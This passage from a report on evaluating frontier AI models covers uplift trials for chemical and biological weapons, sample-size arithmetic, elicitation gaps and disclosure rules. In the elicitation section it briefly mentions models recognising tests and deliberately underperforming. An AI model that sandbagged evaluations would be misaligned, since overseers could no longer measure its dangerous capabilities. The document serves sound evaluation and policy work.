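Other measures favoured the language models. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, participants who used the models reached the step more often than the internet group did. On one of the easier tasks they succeeded 68.8% of the time, compared with 55.3% (p = 0.059). The researchers did not correct these secondary comparisons for multiple testing, because each task tested a distinct skill. They also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.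 A modest benefit therefore looks more likely than none, although the researchers chose the Bayesian analysis after seeing the results.

Small trials can detect large effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied novices doing computer-based work. It had only 10 participants without a science background and 47 with one, yet found that people with language models were about four times as accurate as people without them. The laboratory trial was larger but much less conclusive, because so few people in either group succeeded.

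### A numerical definition of material uplift

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon researchers and outside specialists tried to define material uplift before running a trial. They had 527 non-experts write plans in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some used the model being evaluated, some did not, and some worked first without it and then with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

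Uplift counted as material only if the gain on at least one measure was significant after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the measure's range. The gain had to meet both conditions for people who wrote a new plan with the model and for people who used the model to revise an old one. Only the radiological area met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and results in follow-up tests no longer exceeded the thresholds.

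A stated margin improves on the word "material", but this rule puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects a danger. If the true gain on a measure is exactly 10% of its range, the observed gain will fall short about half the time. Two comparisons have to succeed, so if their errors are independent, the measure has at most about a one-in-four chance of meeting the standard. Missing the standard therefore doesn't rule out material uplift in the other three areas, whereas passing a non-exceedance test with the same 10% margin would.

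### Separating an old model from a new one

Most of these trials compare people who use a model with people who don't, while a rule about jumps needs a comparison between two models. Developers could compare uplift figures from separate trials, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that the published figures for successive models come from small samples and lack uncertainty intervals. An apparent rise from one generation to the next, or the dip at Claude Opus 4.6, may therefore be noise.

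Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model, Beam, with an existing model, Kimi K3, in a trial with ten people using each. Nine people in one group and eight in the other scored zero, and the average scores were 0.4 and 6.6. The difference was not significant, and Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave material uplift. With groups this small, if nobody in one group scores above zero, an exact test finds a significant difference only if at least four people in the other do. Even with eight zeros out of ten, the true rate of scoring above zero could be about 50%.

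A fuller design would have three groups: no AI, the old model and the new model. Because different people use each model, the analyst can't pair their results as with benchmark questions. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test, is roughly:

n = 6.18 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The success rates in this table are invented.

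| Success with no AI, old model, new model | People per group to separate new model from no AI | People per group to separate new model from old | Total for three groups, new against old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 60% | 16 | 75 | 225 |
| 10%, 20%, 30% | 47 | 230 | 690 |
| 5%, 7%, 10% | 340 | 1,070 | 3,200 |

In the middle row, a trial large enough to show that the new model helps people would need to be about five times larger to show that it helps more than the old one. The success rates in the last row are closest to those in the laboratory trial, and a trial at those rates would need about twenty times as many people as the laboratory trial had.

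Showing that a new model is not materially better is just as demanding. If people succeed 20% of the time with either model, a non-exceedance test with a 10-point margin needs about 200 people per group, and one with a 5-point margin needs about 790. The group without AI plays no part in comparing the models, but it shows whether the trial could detect any help at all. If all three groups almost always fail, similar results for the two models are very weak evidence that the new one is not materially better.

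Researchers can run smaller trials if they score progress instead of counting only complete successes. They need about 50 people per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation on a graded scale. However, someone who gets further with a new model may still fail at the last step, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot trial, argues that most such trials will be too small for real statistical power, so researchers should combine the numbers with observations of how participants worked. These observations can show where a model helps and why, which a success rate can't. They are a poor basis for an exemption, however, because a developer could interpret them favourably after seeing the results.

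### What developers should disclose

An outsider can make most of these calculations with a few basic facts, which developers often leave out. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. Among other things, it asks developers to report:

- the number of test items, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results
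- the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and the methods used to draw out its abilities
- how people performed on the same test, or another point of comparison
- what result would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent
- what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance

Readers can use the number of items and runs to work out whether 50 failures came from 50 tasks or from repeated runs of ten. The result that would show absence is, in effect, the missing threshold p₀. If details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement.

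The standard assesses only the quality of reporting, so a developer could comply fully while describing a trial with ten people. It also deals mainly with benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on trials with people. McCaslin and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models describes a controlled trial with people, whose value may be limited if outsiders can't examine its methods. Gupta and colleagues list the gains from Anthropic's tests as 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. A reader would need the number of people in each group and the spread of their scores to judge whether the difference between these gains is real.

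For comparisons between models, a regulator would have to ask for more than the STREAM checklist covers: the margin, the statistical power the developer planned for, and anonymised results for each task and participant. An outside statistician could then redo the comparison when the next model comes out.

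## When the test does not draw out what the model can do

The calculations so far assume that, apart from random noise, a test records everything a model can do. In practice, a score also depends on elicitation, the work an evaluator does to draw out a model's ability. This work includes writing good prompts, supplying tools, allowing enough computing time and fine-tuning the model (training it further on similar tasks). The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model could achieve with good elicitation and what a given test recorded.

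The gap is a bias, so asking more questions doesn't reduce it. A model that needs to run code to do long calculations will fail questions that require them if it has no code tool, however many the evaluator asks.

### How the gap distorts a comparison

When an evaluator compares two models, both gaps affect the result:

observed difference = true difference − new model's gap + reference model's gap

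In an invented example, the new model is truly 8 points better than the reference model, but the test understates the new model's ability by 6 points and the reference model's by 1 point. The observed gain is 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 points. With 3,000 questions, and models that disagree about as often as in the 500-question example, the 90% interval runs from 1.7 to 4.3 points. The new model therefore passes a non-exceedance test with a 5-point margin, although its true gain is 8 points.

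A larger test makes this mistake more likely. The chance of wrongly passing the model is 27% with 500 questions, 81% with 3,000 and over 99% with 10,000. Without the gaps, it would be under 0.1% in all three cases.

The table shows how the gaps affect each test with 3,000 questions.

| Test and conclusion | Is the conclusion true? | Chance of reaching it without gaps | Chance with gaps of 6 and 1 |
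|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority: the new model is better | Yes | Over 99% | 98% |
| Superiority by margin: it is more than 5 points better | Yes | 98% | Under 0.1% |
| Non-exceedance: it is less than 5 points better | No | Under 0.1% | 81% |
| Equivalence: the models are within 5 points | No | Under 0.1% | 81% |

If the test understated both models' capabilities by the same amount, the errors would cancel out in the comparison. But both models would still be more capable than their assessors believed, which matters if the reference model's safety depends on its capabilities staying below a dangerous level.

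### Which model has the larger gap

The gap between what a model can do and what the test shows is often larger for the new model, because evaluators have had less time to learn how to use it. METR first runs each model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses an agent program and fixes spurious failures. It then runs each task in the main test six times and checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. This usually takes at least one to two weeks, while users of a released model have months to find better methods.

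Giving every model the same limited computing time may also underestimate newer models' ability more than older models'. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from extra computing time than older ones do.

The reverse can happen when a developer compares a new model with an old score on file. In one of AISI's comparisons of models on simulated cyberattacks, recent models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had at most 10 million. Some of the recent models' lead could therefore come from the larger budget. If two models were equally good but the test missed 6 points of the old one's ability and 1 point of the new one's, the new model would appear 5 points better, which would lead to an unnecessary assessment.

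Models may also recognise tests or underperform on purpose. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs sometimes expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and a 2024 study cited in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) showed that language models can strategically underperform.

### Assay sensitivity

Drug regulators have a similar problem with badly run trials. ICH E10, which the FDA publishes as guidance, warns that a trial can lose its ability to detect real differences, called assay sensitivity, if patients skip doses, take other medicines or would have recovered anyway. These problems make the treatments look more alike, so an ineffective drug may pass a non-inferiority trial, whereas a superiority trial would only fail to show that a drug works.

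A company running a non-inferiority trial therefore has more reason to reduce random noise, which makes the trial harder to pass, than to prevent such faults. A developer seeking an exemption has the same incentives, because under a non-exceedance rule it benefits from asking more questions but not from drawing out more of the new model's ability.

Poor conduct in a drug trial tends to blur the difference between treatments, while poor elicitation can affect just one model. This is closer to the dosing problem that ICH E10 warns about, where a drug may look less effective than its rival only because the researchers gave too little of it. A superiority claim is therefore also unsafe if the evaluator did too little to draw out the reference model's ability.

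Under ICH E10, evidence for assay sensitivity must show that earlier trials of similar design regularly separated effective treatments from ineffective ones, and that the new trial was run well enough to preserve that ability. For some conditions, including depression, the evidence from earlier trials is often missing because drugs that work don't reliably beat a placebo. If assay sensitivity is doubtful from the start, the European Medicines Agency advises against a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group. It also expects companies to decide in advance how they will check assay sensitivity.

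### How large elicitation effects are

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a model after training, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their results are the usual source for the claim that such methods can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the computation would. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives the same range. The methods it lists include better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and agent programs that guide a model through repeated attempts.

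If a tenfold increase in computation adds 5 points to a test score, as in the earlier example of Effective Compute, that range corresponds to 3.5 to 6.5 points. Even the lower end of the range exceeds the fourfold increase that once triggered a comprehensive assessment at Anthropic.

AISI's 2026 measurements show how much the computing budget alone can matter. Each time horizon in the table is the length of hacking task at which a model is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

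| Test | Change in tokens per task | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
| Hacking, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Hacking, current leading models | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours |
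| HealthBench (health care) | Up to the usual budget | Every model's score levelled off |

The larger budget multiplied the leading models' time horizons by seven, which is nearly three doublings. If the margin is one doubling, an evaluator's choice of budget could therefore matter more than the difference between the models. AISI also found that the trend in progress among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

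A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. One of AISI's simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Fifty failures with 10 million tokens each would be almost no evidence about the success rate with 50 million.

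About 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of narrower hacking tests were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. If a new model could solve those tasks and the reference model could not, a smaller budget would hide a gain of about 8 percentage points. AISI and the security company Irregular similarly concluded in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

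AISI finds that more computing time helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak. A large computing budget may therefore achieve little if the agent has no tools for testing its answers.

A failure at one step can also hide ability at a later one. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on an industrial control system, the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network. AISI noted that this didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. A changed version of the model later completed the attack, so better elicitation may not explain that success.

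### Giving both models the same chance

The simplest remedy is to test both models the same way. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, recommends that developers use consistent prompts and testing procedures when comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. It also recommends distinguishing refusals from inability. Suppose a new model refuses to answer 6% of the test questions but could have answered all of those correctly. Marking the refusals as failures lowers its score by 6 percentage points.

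Equal treatment does not guarantee equal gaps, however. In this invented example, both models have the same budget in each row.

| Tokens per task | Reference model | New model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 50% | 53% | 3 points |
| 10 million | 54% | 60% | 6 points |
| 50 million | 55% | 63% | 8 points |

Testing both models only at the smallest budget would treat them equally but miss most of the gain. It is better to measure both at several budgets and base the decision on a budget where neither score is still rising. AISI is trying to identify such "minimum informative budgets" by checking when a model stops solving harder tasks. If the lead is still growing at the largest budget the evaluator can use, the data can't support an exemption.

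*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that when a model's score stops rising with more tokens, the cause may be the test procedure rather than the model's own limit. For example, an agent program that deletes a model's notes too early could stop the model from making progress on long tasks, however many tokens it had.

The evaluator should also retest the reference model with any methods that have appeared since its assessment. This prevents an outdated score from exaggerating the new model's gain, but it can also show that the margin should be smaller. In the earlier example of a margin based on risk, a reference score of 60% gave a margin of 6 points. If better methods raise that score to 66%, the margin falls to 3 points.

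### Positive controls

Researchers include a positive control, a case with a known answer, to check that a test can find that answer. The placebo group in a three-group drug trial serves this purpose because an established drug should outperform the placebo.

A regulator could check the planned procedure on two older models whose difference is well known. Suppose months of thorough testing have shown that one is 8 points better than the other. Evaluators who don't know this result test both models under the procedure, with the same time limit they will have for the new model. If they find a lead of only 3 points, the procedure has missed 5 points of a real improvement, and passing it with a 5-point margin would be weak evidence that a new model is less than 5 points better than earlier ones.

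The control should resemble the improvement that worries the regulator. Comparing a leading model with a very weak one shows only that the test can detect a large difference. Detecting progress on short tasks also doesn't show that the test would detect it on long ones. The regulator should use the whole test, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, even though they were better on average.

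A successful control shows that the procedure would have detected a past improvement. The next model may improve in a way that shows only with a different tool or a much larger budget. The same limit applies in ICH E10, where evidence that one type of trial can tell treatments apart does not carry over to trials with a different design.

### Tipping points and allowances

In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst calculates how large an unrecorded gap would have to be to change the verdict. For a non-exceedance test, this is the distance from the upper end of the 90% interval to the margin. In the example with 3,000 questions:

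tipping point = 5 − 4.3 = 0.7 points

The verdict changes if the test missed at least 0.7 points more of the new model's ability than of the reference model's. In the example, it missed 5 points more. More questions would help only a little, because the tipping point, now 0.7 points, can never rise above 2 when the observed lead is 3.

The analyst then has to judge whether a gap of that size is plausible. Here it clearly is, because changing the wording of a prompt moved average scores by up to 1.4 points in Messing's study, and changing the computer's resources moved one model's score by 6 points in Anthropic's. If the new model had instead scored 4 points below the reference model, the tipping point would have been 7.7 points, and the gaps in the example would not have changed the verdict. Such comparisons are therefore most convincing for models that are clearly weaker than one already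 assessed.

The European Medicines Agency recommends similar checks. When a new trial differs from the older trials used to set its non-inferiority margin, the agency expects companies to estimate the possible bias under a range of plausible scenarios. It also wants sensitivity analyses to focus on the situation where a false finding of non-inferiority is most likely.

A regulator can instead build an allowance, b, into the rule for passing:

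observed lead + 1.645 × standard error + b < margin

This is one way to apply the "sufficiently wide safety margin" in the EU's Code of Practice. A wider safety margin allows a smaller difference between the models. The European Medicines Agency likewise expects a stricter margin when a company knows its trial differs from the earlier ones.

With an allowance of 2 points and a margin of 5, the test needs about 1,300 questions to give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing, compared with 470 without the allowance. With an allowance of 5 points, the model would have to score below the reference model to pass. A regulator who bases the allowance on the measured effects of elicitation may therefore be unable to grant exemptions after a major release. Minor updates are easier to exempt because the same elicitation methods usually work on both versions, so most of the gap between measured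 and actual ability cancels out when their scores are compared.

### Whether anyone can bound an unseen gap

The objection to relying on any of these remedies is that they reveal only what known methods can reveal. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators who want to rule out harm by an autonomous AI system must get close to the true limit of its abilities. Evaluators could fail because they don't know the best method or because the model underperforms on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart find it unclear how anyone could justify assuming full elicitation in this case. Similarly, the European Medicines Agency notes that the size of the bias from poor assay sensitivity in a trial is generally unknown, so doubts about it can make a result impossible to interpret.

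Past models give only a rough bound on how much ability a test will miss in the next one. Suppose a developer retests its old models a year after release and records the gap, meaning how much ability the first test missed. If the next model's gap is drawn from the same distribution as the past ones, the chance that it exceeds the largest of n past gaps is 1 / (n + 1). With five past models, that chance is about 17%. The developer would need 19 to reduce it to 5%. The assumption that the gaps share a distribution is also doubtful, since AISI's results suggest that tests with fixed budgets miss more of newer models' abilities.

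The case for a bound is stronger when the danger comes from people misusing a model. The evaluator then only has to draw out at least as much capability as those people could, rather than find the model's limit. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be possible if evaluators have much better access than the public. For example, evaluators could fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public could use the model only through a monitored service.

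That advantage can disappear. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, attackers can fine-tune the model too, and the developer can't withdraw it when someone finds a better method. Even without publication, falling prices let more people afford large computing budgets. An exemption based on misuse tests should therefore specify the attackers it assumes and their resources, and it should expire. For autonomous systems, the case against a bound is more convincing, and a non-exceedance test alone should not justify an exemption.

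### What the EU Code and companies require and disclose

Appendix 3.2 of the EU's Code of Practice requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" in model evaluations. Signatories must minimise both under-elicitation and the risk of deception by the model. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers, as well as the tools and agent programs that signatories expect people to use with the model. This minimum fits the argument for a bound on misuse, but the Code leaves signatories to decide which misusers are relevant.

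The Code also requires enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower scores artificially. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The Code's examples of how to show that an evaluation is sound include measuring statistical power and rerunning tests with prompts of different strengths. Developers could use those reruns to estimate how much a score depends on elicitation.

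It is less clear how these duties apply to a developer seeking an exemption. Appendix 2.2 relies on "light-weight benchmarks", but requires developers to run them under the same measure as other model evaluations. The natural reading is that state-of-the-art elicitation is still necessary. That can be expensive if a task needs 50 million tokens, so thorough elicitation conflicts with keeping the test quick. The appendix also doesn't explicitly require equal effort for the two models, a new test of the reference model or a positive control.

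Companies have made similar commitments voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation during evaluations as a common element of these policies. But Anthropic acknowledged in 2024, when reviewing the first year under its policy, that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, compared what eight developers disclosed about elicitation for one of their models:

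| Developer | What it disclosed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Flexible token limits and tools in hacking tests; several attempts, improved prompts and a version trained not to refuse in weapons-related tests |
| OpenAI | Tools and 12 attempts in hacking tests; special training, agent programs and prompts "where relevant", without saying in which tests |
| Google DeepMind | Agent programs, tools and 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests; time limits and numbers of runs in AI research tests |
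| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | Nothing |

The number of attempts allowed per task can change a score a lot. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts at a task has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, and a 93% chance in 12. A developer that allowed the reference model 12 attempts and the new model five could make the new model look much weaker even if the two were equally capable.

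For an outsider to check an exemption, the developer would therefore have to publish both models' scores at each budget, the number of attempts, the result of a positive control and the tipping point, as well as a list of methods. The outsider could then see how much hidden ability would overturn the verdict, and judge whether the developer had looked hard enough for it.
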